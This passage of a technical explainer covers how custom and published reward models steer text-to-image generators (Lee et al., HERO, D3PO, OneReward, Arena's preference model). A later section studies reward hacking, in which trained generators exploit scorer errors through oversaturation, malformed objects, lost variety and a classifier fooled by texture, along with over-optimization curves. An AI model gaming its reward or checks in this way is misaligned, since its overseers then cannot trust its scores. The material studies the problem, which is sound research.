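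The furniture retailer from the first section would start by deciding what makes a picture of a room usable, for example that nothing blocks the door and every chair has all its legs. It would then create pictures with the generator it plans to steer, so that the labels cover that generator's faults. Staff would label each picture as usable or unusable, and the retailer would train the reward model on those labels, usually building on an existing image network. It should then test the reward model on new rooms and new prompts, because a network can memorize a few thousand labels without learning what makes a room usable. If the reward model passes, the retailer can use it to steer the generator with any of the methods described earlier.

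### An early example: counts, colours and backgrounds

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed these steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often ignored details of a prompt. They built 2,774 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city", from 25 objects, nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds. The model generated 27,528 pictures. Two people marked each one "good" if it matched the prompt and "bad" if it didn't, and skipped it if they couldn't decide. They marked 70% of the pictures for colour prompts "good", but only 34% of those for counting prompts.

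The reward model was a small network that took CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt as input. Its main loss was the squared difference between its output and the label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. A second loss got more information out of each good picture. If a picture correctly shows a red dog, then "blue dog" and "green dog" are wrong descriptions of it, and nobody has to label them. A program wrote such altered prompts, and the network had to pick the original $z_i$ from the full list:

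$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, z_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,r(x, z_j)/T}}$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in score. If $T = 0.2$ and the network gives the picture 0.9 for "red dog" and 0.5 for each of the other two, the original prompt gets a probability of 79%. Training pushes the scores further apart.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the reward model gave the higher score to the picture a person preferred, using pictures it had not seen. For prompts with objects missing from the labelled data, it did so about 80% of the time, more often than plain CLIP similarity. The second loss improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, while halving the number of pictures per prompt reduced it on both.

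They then retrained the generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The choice of pictures had a large effect:

| Pictures used to retrain the generator | Average reward | Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Labelled pictures only | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Also 16,000 unlabelled pictures | 0.79 | 21.02 |
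| Also 625,000 pictures from the original training data | 0.79 | 16.76 |

A reward model can be more useful than the labels it was trained on because it can also score unlabelled pictures. It scored the 16,000 in this experiment, and both measures improved.

Nine people compared the final generator with the base model on each of 120 prompts. For half the prompts, at least seven of the nine thought the final generator's pictures matched the text better. The base model did slightly better on image quality, winning by that margin on 15% of prompts and losing by it on 10%. Some of the final generator's pictures were oversaturated or repeated an object. The labellers had judged mainly whether pictures matched the prompt, and had given good marks to similar oversaturated pictures.

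The reward model was also useful without retraining the generator. Lee and colleagues generated 16 pictures per prompt with the base model and kept the four with the highest rewards. Compared with these pictures, the retrained generator's matched the prompt better for 20% of prompts and worse for 10%, but their image quality was better for only 3% and worse for 20%. For a user with enough computing power to generate the extra pictures, selection was arguably the better choice in 2023. Lee and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to do better than weighted retraining. *Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) then applied reinforcement learning, using a policy gradient.

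### A reward from a few hundred labels

Labelling 27,000 pictures is too much work for someone who only wants to fix one prompt. For *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) needed about 500 labels, which they collected while the generator was training.

Their method, HERO, works on one prompt at a time. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes 64 pictures. One person marks the good ones and picks the best of them, and the rest count as bad. A small network $E$ then learns to turn each picture, in the compressed form the generator works with, into a list of 4,096 numbers. Training compares these lists by cosine similarity $S$, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the best picture $b$, a good picture $g$ and a bad picture $d$, the loss is

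$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - S(b, g) + S(b, d)\big)$$

If the good picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the best one and the bad picture 0.6, the loss is $0.5 - 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.2$. The loss reaches zero once the good picture's similarity is at least 0.5 higher than the bad picture's. The published formula swaps the two similarities, presumably by mistake, since that would push good pictures away from the best one. During training, a few extra layers process the lists before the comparison, but the reward doesn't use them.

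The reward for a picture $x$ is its similarity to the best picture of the round:

$$r(x) = \frac{E(x) \cdot E(b)}{\lVert E(x) \rVert\, \lVert E(b) \rVert}$$

The best picture scores 1. Two good pictures might score 0.9 and 0.6, and two bad ones 0.2 and 0, whereas the labels alone would give 1, 1, 0 and 0. The finer scores give the generator more to learn from, but no one judged the first good picture better than the second. Their order depends on how the network arranges the pictures, so if the best picture happens to show a white vase, other pictures with white vases may score higher for that reason alone.

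DDPO then updates the generator with these rewards. To save time, HERO trains on only the last few denoising steps, which cut a round of training from 595 seconds to 150 in one test with pictures generated in 20 steps. In the next round, half of the pictures start from noise close to that of the best picture and half from noise close to that of the good ones, instead of from entirely random noise. The finished generator also starts from this selected noise.

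HERO's network $E$ is a small custom-trained reward model, since it outputs a reward and learns from labels gathered for one task. Hiranaka and colleagues nevertheless describe HERO as bypassing reward model training, because it avoids the large datasets that such training usually requires. HERO scores only pictures that a person has just labelled, whereas the model that Lee's team trained had to score unlabelled ones. This difference helps explain why HERO needs so few labels.

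### What 512 labels achieved

The main experiment used four prompts and eight rounds, or 512 labels per run. Three people each labelled one run per prompt and then judged the results. Their conditions for success included requirements that the prompt didn't state. For "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window", the image must not show the outside of the viewer's own train, and any rails had to be usable, with no 90-degree turns.

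The table gives the percentage of successful pictures. "Rewritten prompt" is the base model with a longer prompt written by GPT-4. DreamBooth is an older method that trains a generator on a few example pictures, in this case the four that the evaluator liked best in the first batch. The PickScore row comes from a separate experiment in the appendix that trained the same generator with DDPO and PickScore for 50 rounds.

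| Method | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat sitting in a cardboard box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.4 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Rewritten prompt | 47.9 | 36.5 | 27.6 | 93.8 |
| DreamBooth | 47.9 | 45.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| DDPO with PickScore | 71.0 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 37.5 |
| HERO | 80.7 | 75.0 | 91.2 | 99.5 |

HERO had the highest success rate on every prompt, but its lead over the simpler methods varied widely. GPT-4's rewrite of the mountain prompt came within six points of HERO without any labels or training. The rewrite mentioned the window frame and reflections of the train's interior, which the original prompt left out. On the narcissus prompt, using four example pictures nearly matched HERO. HERO's lead over those two methods was clearest on the rose and cat prompts, though its results on both varied by more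 than ten points between evaluators.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tested which parts of the reward mattered, using the narcissus prompt and judging 200 pictures per version:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 40% |
| 1 for good or best, 0 for bad | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good picture, without the learned network | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good picture, with the learned network | 82% |
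| Similarity to the best picture, with the learned network (full method) | 91% |

The good and bad labels alone accounted for 38 of the 51 points gained, so a developer who wants a simple reward could use them directly. The learned network helped mainly in combination with the "best" label. The 13-point difference is larger than chance would normally produce with 200 pictures, but the test covered only one prompt.

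HERO's lead over PickScore and the base model reflects its choice of starting noise as well as its reward. On the cat prompt, success rose much more slowly when each round started from ordinary random noise. HERO can only raise the share of pictures that succeed, and the evaluator needs some good ones to begin with.

### Correcting hands, and training without a reward model

For a harder task, Hiranaka and colleagues used the prompt "1 hand". They counted a picture as a success if the hand had exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, and a possible pose. The base model's success rate was 11.9%. HERO raised it to 34.2% with 1,152 labels, collected over nine rounds of 128 pictures.

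They took the prompt from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, who had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels. Yang and colleagues considered a reward model for deformed hands too costly, because it would need a large set of deformed and normal pictures, a suitable network and a lot of tuning. Their method, D3PO, changes the generator directly with the labels. For a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$, the loss at each denoising step is

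$$L_t = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+_{t-1} \mid x^+_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+_{t-1} \mid x^+_t, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^-_{t-1} \mid x^-_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-_{t-1} \mid x^-_t, c)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the score with a logarithm that measures how much more probable the step has become than under a reference model. Training makes the steps that led to the preferred picture more probable and the others less so. The method assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the matching step towards the rejected one, which can't always be true, since a picture of a good hand may share its early steps with a picture of a bad one. Treating each step separately keeps memory use manageable. Yang's team estimated that training on whole paths at once would take more than 100 GB of graphics memory.

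In tests on rewards with known values, D3PO learned only from which of two pictures had the smaller file, the larger file or the higher LAION aesthetic score. It did almost as well as methods that received the values themselves. In a test with people, 16 evaluators compared two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts per round, for ten rounds. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts from four versions of the generator. They chose D3PO's version 55.7% of the time and a version retrained with weighted rewards 18.7%.

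D3PO improves the generator but doesn't produce a reward model. A developer with a reward model can reuse it to score new pictures, choose the best of 16, or steer the next version of the generator. With D3PO, a person has to judge the pictures again for each of these tasks.

HERO needed less than a quarter as many labels as D3PO for about the same result. Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's figure from the original publication, so different people judged the two sets of hands. HERO's evaluator also has to choose a best picture in each round, which took up to 10 seconds, compared with about half a second to mark one picture as good or bad. If each choice counts as 20 ordinary labels, HERO's total rises to 1,332, still far below D3PO's 5,000. At these speeds, labelling takes about 11 minutes in total, and the evaluator would spend longer waiting for the generator to train.

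### When general taste points the wrong way

PickScore was trained on more than 580,000 judgments, over a thousand times as many as one HERO run collects, but it gave lower success rates than HERO on all four prompts. It still helped considerably on three of them and doubled the base model's success rate on the blue rose. PickScore takes the prompt as input, so it can score a picture with one blue rose higher than a picture with three red ones.

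On the mountain prompt, the success rate fell from 41.2% to 37.5%. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that the task conflicts with general taste, because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in front of it. This fits PickScore's known tendency to score better-looking pictures above more faithful ones. With about 200 pictures for each version, the drop is small enough to be chance. Still, 50 rounds of training brought no measured gain on a prompt where a rewrite alone reached 93.8%. PickScore also had no information about the evaluators' extra conditions, such as usable rails.

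These experiments are from 2024 and used a generator from 2022. Newer vision-language models answer most yes/no questions about a picture correctly, so a developer today could probably check for a train window by asking one of these models, and collect labels only for conditions that are harder to put into words.

### One judge for several editing tasks

Companies train custom reward models on a much larger scale. In *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one at ByteDance for image editing, where a user marks an area of a picture and asks the program to fill it, remove an object from it or extend the picture beyond its edges. Ordinary scorers do poorly here, because most of the picture stays the same and dominates the score. The tasks also conflict, since a convincing new object in the marked area is a success if the user asked for one but a failure if the user wanted something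 removed.

To collect labels, Gong and colleagues generated several candidates for each request, varying the sampler's settings to get a range of quality. Annotators compared four candidates and picked the best and worst on each criterion separately. For filling and extending, the criteria were match with the text, structure, consistency with the surroundings, and looks. For removal, the only criterion was whether the object was gone and the area clean. If the candidates hardly differed on a criterion, annotators skipped that criterion.

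The reward model is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, further trained on these choices. It receives two pictures and a question that names the task and the criterion, and has to say whether the first picture is better. On test pairs it chose correctly this often:

| Task | Match with text | Consistency | Structure | Looks | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 83.8% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 72.1% | – |
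| Extend | 80.4% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% | – |
| Remove | – | – | – | – | 84.9% |

These pairs are easier to judge than the ones in steering, because each compares the best of four pictures with the worst. An accuracy of only 71% on them suggests that the reward for looks is fairly noisy.

During steering, the reward model compares a picture from the generator being trained with one from a reference generator for the same request. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over the criteria. Because the reward is differentiable, the program can use its gradient to train the generator. The program stops trying to raise the probability once it passes a fixed limit.

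Forty people then judged whether the edited pictures were usable:

| Task | Steered generator | Best competing product |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | 69.0% | 52.1% (Higgsfield) |
| Extend, with a prompt | 64.7% | 63.1% (Ideogram) |
| Extend, without a prompt | 87.5% | 73.7% (Ideogram) |
| Remove | 82.2% | 74.0% (Adobe Photoshop) |

These gaps don't isolate the reward's effect because the products also have different base models. In the comparison between the generator and its own base model, which does measure that effect, people preferred the steered version more often on every task. This is good evidence that one reward model can serve tasks with opposite goals, provided the question specifies the task.

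### Five million votes

The largest preference dataset among these experiments comes from Arena, a company with a website where visitors choose which of two pictures from unnamed generators they prefer. Ban and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. Their model is Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, with one added layer that outputs a score. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, making small random changes to the pictures' brightness, colour and graininess so that the model would rely less on such details.

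They wanted to know how many votes a preference model needs before it steers well. They saved copies of it at several points in its training, used each copy to steer FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter open generator, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with the base model's pictures on 1,000 prompts:

| Vote pairs seen by the preference model | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
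| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

The first tenfold increase added seven percentage points, and the last increase, which was slightly more than tenfold, added about three. Each run used a single random seed, and the 95% interval around the final figure is 0.617 to 0.666. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the gain from the last increase could be partly due to chance.

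Every run on the curve also combined the preference model with checklist rewards for following the prompt, so the curve shows how the mixture improves. With the full preference model as the only reward, the win rate was 0.507, about level with the base model.

The curve mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more training, so it probably understates what a small dataset can do. Arena's model was trained on each pair once, in batches of about 1,000, so the low figure for 10,000 pairs comes from a copy that had received only about ten updates. A developer with only 10,000 pairs can train on them several times and adjust the training to suit.

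The choice of judge matters even more. Ban and colleagues repeated the final run with PickScore in place of their own preference model:

| Preference model in the reward | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's model | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| PickScore | 0.581 | 0.611 |

Gemini rates the version trained with Arena's model higher, while GPT-5.4 rates the one trained with PickScore higher, in both cases by more than the margin of error. PickScore is free, dates from 2023 and was trained on about a tenth as many judgments. These results leave it unclear whether training on millions of newer votes produced a better reward model. A developer with a general goal such as "pictures people like" should try a published model before collecting votes.

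### Few labellers and narrow coverage

When only a few people label the training pictures, the reward reflects their habits. Two people labelled all the pictures for Lee's team. In HERO, each run used one person's feedback, and that person also decided whether the run had succeeded and judged the competing methods. This does little harm when checking whether a hand has five fingers, but on matters of taste the success rate partly measures how well the generator learned that person's preferences. That may be exactly what the user wants. One HERO evaluator preferred green mountains and another snowy ones, and each got a generator that produced them, even for a related prompt.

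Using more labellers makes the reward more representative, but it also averages out individual tastes. Someone training a generator for private use needs only their own labels, while a company with many customers needs a larger group of labellers. The company should also have other people judge the result, as Yang's team did with five new evaluators.

Another problem is that a reward model can learn only the distinctions that appear in its labels. The reward model in the 2023 experiment didn't penalise oversaturated pictures because nobody had been asked to mark them down. Lee and colleagues concluded that labellers should look for a wider range of faults, including odd colours, wrong anatomy and impossible physics. Using separate criteria, as in OneReward, helps but can still leave gaps. ByteDance's annotators gave a single verdict on consistency, which covered colour, texture and lighting.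 In the final test, which scored texture and style separately, the steered generator had the lowest style score of all the products on both kinds of extension. Gong and colleagues plan to address this with more detailed labels.

HERO has the narrowest coverage. Its reward doesn't take the prompt as input and measures similarity to one picture, so a developer with 50 unrelated prompts to fix would need to label 50 runs. At 512 labels each, that comes to 25,600 labels, close to the number Lee's team collected for a reward model covering thousands of prompts.

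### Labels that go out of date

Even broad and careful labels cover only pictures that existed when the labeling was done. Steering changes the generator, so the reward model eventually has to score pictures unlike any it was trained on. Suppose the base model's bad hands nearly always have too few fingers. A reward model trained on them may learn that more fingers are better, which works until the generator starts drawing six-fingered hands. Testing on the original pictures wouldn't reveal the error, because they contain few such hands.

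HERO and D3PO correct this by having people label new pictures from the current generator in every round, so a six-fingered hand gets a bad mark as soon as it appears. Each round, HERO also trains its network further on the new batch and measures similarity to a new best picture, while D3PO updates its reference model. Lee's team had described labelling, reward training and steering as a cycle to repeat, but all their labelled pictures came from the original generator.

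Gong and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive approach, letting the reference generator improve along with the one in training. A fixed reference becomes too easy to beat, and the reward then gives little information about which pictures are better. Updating the reference keeps the comparison close and saves memory, and it gave competitive results in sample pictures. But the reward model still relies on the original labels. Arena's votes are recent and cover many generators, so a steered generator is less likely to produce pictures entirely unlike those in the training data, but none of the votes in that data were on the steered generator's own pictures.

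The main obstacle to fresh labels is the number of pictures. Arena's steering runs generated 1,152 pictures in each of 150 rounds, or 172,800 in total. At HERO's rate of half a second per picture, one person would need 24 hours without a break to label them all, and the graphics processors would be idle while they did. A developer at that scale could instead have people label a small sample from each round, compare those labels with the reward model's scores, and train the model further when the two start to differ.

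## How each kind of reward gets exploited

Steering a generator towards high-scoring pictures moves it towards unfamiliar ones, on which nobody has checked the reward. A picture can score well because it is good or because its reward is mistakenly high, and the update makes both kinds of picture more likely.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a score is the sum of a picture's true quality $X$ and an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated what a high score is then worth. If both parts follow bell curves with an average of zero, outputs with a score of $s$ have an average quality of

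$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

With any noisy reward, choosing pictures with high scores also means choosing pictures whose errors happened to raise their scores. If quality has twice the variance of the error, a picture that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points better than the mean, and the third point is error.

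Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better picture, so further training would improve pictures less than the score suggests but would never make them worse. Pictures get worse as the score rises only if the reward model's errors grow as the generator produces images unlike those the model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to prefer more fingers may score a six-fingered hand above a normal one. Fixed scoring procedures have the same weakness because programmers write them with ordinary pictures in mind. Training on a file-size rule has produced pure noise, and training on a captioning reward has produced pictures with the requested number written on them.

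### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues call this decline over-optimization. Measuring it with human judgments would be expensive, because the effects are small and the curve needs many points. They therefore treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of written answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. With these smaller models, they steered language models from the GPT-3 series, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$N$ selection.

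As the smaller model's score climbed, the true score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the true score well:

$$R_{\text{selection}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping distance, which is $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with selection and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with reinforcement learning. The whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance with selection and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the selection formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

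Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from steering, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

All these measurements come from language models, and the "truth" was another model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to language models trained with methods that, like D3PO, learn from preferences without a reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the truth and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve.

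### Two reward models from the same labels

The closest measurement on an image generator comes from Yang and colleagues' tests of DiT-Reward, their preference model built from an image generator. They steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice with Flow-GRPO, once using DiT-Reward as the reward and once using HPSv3. Both reward models were trained on the same mixture of preference data, and both runs used the same prompts, group size of 16 pictures and KL penalty. Every 60 steps, the generator from each run made pictures for 2,048 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded each picture from 1 to 10.

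In the DiT-Reward run, the reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 6 points implies that people should choose the steered picture 99.8% of the time. The outside grades changed far less, and they peaked while the reward was still rising, as on the curve for language models. The researchers plotted the grades against training steps instead of distance from the base model, so the runs don't test the formula for that curve.

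| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Steered with HPSv3, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Steered with DiT-Reward, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.41 | 7.02 |

GPT-5 graded the generator trained with HPSv3 slightly below the base model on average, although HPSv3 predicts human choices well. The generator trained with DiT-Reward got a higher overall grade than the HPSv3 generator from both judges at every checkpoint. It did better on visual quality, realism and detail, while the HPSv3 generator matched prompts slightly better late in training.

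By about step 1020, both generators visibly exploited their rewards. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the pictures converged on a few styles and followed the prompt less closely. The HPSv3 run also increased saturation and contrast, sometimes until colours and shapes became implausible, whereas the DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure better but produced muted colours, unrequested faces and a weaker match with the prompt.

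Yang and colleagues suggest that a network trained to draw pictures has learned more about structure, while one trained to interpret them is better at following text. The runs fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the two reward models also had different loss functions, and DiT-Reward scored compressed latents while HPSv3 scored finished pictures. Still, a developer can't predict a reward model's faults from its labels alone, and has to steer a generator with it and inspect the results.

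### Four rewards on one generator

Both of those rewards measure general preference. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards of different kinds. Their generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version four times on the same prompts:

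- with HPS, the preference model;
- with Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- with a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- with HPS and the detector together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 for the HPS run, because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. They tracked all three rewards and five other scores: the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA (which measures distortion), VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

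| Reward used alone | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, fine-tuned VLM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, less accurate objects and placement |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| Fine-tuned VLM | Fine-tuned VLM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Much the same as with the detector |

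Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, moderate improvements, but the pictures still looked oversaturated and unrealistic. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the four runs. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends.

Each change follows from what the reward measures. HPS gives higher scores to striking colours, so colours became more striking. A detector most easily finds a large object on a plain background, so scenes became plainer.

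Some faults appeared in all four runs. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, objects overlapped their own outlines, and in one picture a human body had a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether an object is properly formed. A detector can recognize a racket with a bent frame, and the picture then gets the same reward as one with a well-formed racket.

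The sample pictures show that these faults survive training. They are weaker evidence that training causes the faults, because Hong and colleagues didn't count faults before and after training. The team did track an artefact score, which covers visible faults of this kind, and it did not meaningfully improve under any of the four rewards.

A separate test complicates the picture. GPT-4o graded the finished generators on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, such as which food is traditional at the Mid-Autumn Festival:

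| Reward | Consistency with prompt, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency with prompt, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

On the small generator, every reward improved both grades, so the falling scores during training don't prove that the pictures got worse overall. A weak generator may have more to gain from any sensible reward. The clearest case of hacking is HPS on the large generator, where GPT-4o's grade for the pictures' looks rose from 0.553 to 0.653 while realism and consistency with the prompt both fell. The detector also made the large generator's pictures somewhat less realistic.

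### Malformed objects that still score well

Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards directly. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people judged free of artefacts and one that contained them, both for the same prompt. A scorer earned 1 point if it gave the clean picture the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing for the reverse. The last column below leaves out ties:

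| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy, ties as half | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
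| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually score within 0.07 of 0.50, so HPS and DeQA are no better than chance at this task. The aesthetic score is worse than chance, so training on it may encourage artefacts.

The detector and HPS have similar averages, 0.58 and 0.53, but they fail in different ways. HPS ranked the faulty picture first in 94 pairs, and the detector did so in only 13. The detector's average is low because it tied on 143 pairs, or 71%, and each tie counts as half a point. When it did separate the pictures, it was right 78% of the time. In a group-relative update, HPS would often push the generator towards the faulty picture, while the detector would usually give both pictures the same advantage. A tie does less harm, but it doesn't train the generator to draw the object properly.

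One pair of pictures, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", shows both problems. HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290. The detector gave both 0.9, and the fine-tuned VLM gave the clean picture 0.6 and the faulty one 1.0. Of the scorers in the table, only ImageReward ranked the clean picture higher in a clear majority of all pairs, and it still got 62 pairs wrong.

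### Loss of variety

Even a reward with no errors can also do harm. The basic objective is the average score, and a generator maximizes it by making only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. If a castle at sunset scores 0.90 and a castle in fog scores 0.89, the best policy is to draw the castle at sunset every time. A KL penalty reduces this effect.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call the result preference mode collapse and count it as a form of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues presented the work at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, together with a test called DivGenBench. The test has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

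- **Faces.** The prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between all pairs of faces, so lower is better.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles. A program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated picture and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the generator covers, relative to what real paintings cover.
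- **Layout.** The generator draws the same prompt several times, for example three boats on a white background. The score is higher when the objects' boxes overlap less from one picture to the next.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for dim, muted or neon pictures, for example. The score adds up the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast across the results.

They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, using two group-relative methods:

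| Generator | HPSv2.1 reward | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, keeping a quarter of the base model's coverage of styles. Twenty people compared sets of pictures from the base model and several trained versions, and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

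Three of the four measures use prompts that explicitly ask for different things. If a generator produces a glossy colour picture when the prompt asks for a black-and-white photograph, it loses variety but also fails to follow the prompt, and these scores don't separate the two failures. The layout score comes closest to measuring variety in the ordinary sense, because it compares pictures made for the same prompt. It fell by almost a third under Flow-GRPO.

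Steering with a reward can also make the people in generated pictures less varied. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) steered Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward and measured how far the skin tones in its pictures departed from an even split over four categories. The measure rose from 0.57 to 0.66, where 0 is an even split and 0.87 means everyone falls into one category. Nothing in the prompts or the reward mentioned skin tone.

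### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

DRaFT and ReFL follow the gradient of the reward, so they may find the reward's errors more easily than a policy gradient method, which can only reinforce pictures that the generator already makes. In 2023, Clark and colleagues showed that a gradient can target such an error precisely. They steered Stable Diffusion until an image classifier labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The generator kept the shape of the mouse and added the cat-like texture that the classifier relied on.

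Zhang and colleagues proposed the general claim as a hypothesis, after training five versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. People then compared the results on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison:

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted retraining | No | 0.438 | 2 |
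| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| RAFT (repeated retraining on the best pictures) | No | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score, 1.290, but people ranked it fourth. Its pictures contained excessive detail and fine noise. A policy gradient might produce the same flaws if it pushed the reward that far. DRaFT and the policy gradient are a fairer comparison because their scores were almost the same, and people preferred the policy gradient. This is the best evidence for the claim, though the update rule wasn't the only difference. The policy gradient run also included the base model's ordinary training loss to limit over-optimization, and the version of DRaFT that Clark's team published doesn't.

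Other evidence for the claim mostly concerns speed. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), ReFL had over-optimized by its 14th training step. DDPO had hardly changed the base model by then, so it can't have exploited the reward much. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes reinforcement learning as less prone to over-optimization but less sample-efficient.

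The variety tests appear to point the other way, but they provide little evidence about what gradient access does when a reward climbs. Chen and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with SRPO, which uses the reward's gradient, and the model kept far more variety than it did with the two group-relative methods. Its style score was 0.234, above even the base model's. However, SRPO trained for 20 steps and the others for 300, and its HPSv2.1 score ended at 0.296, below the base model's 0.310, so by that measure it had not optimized the reward at all.

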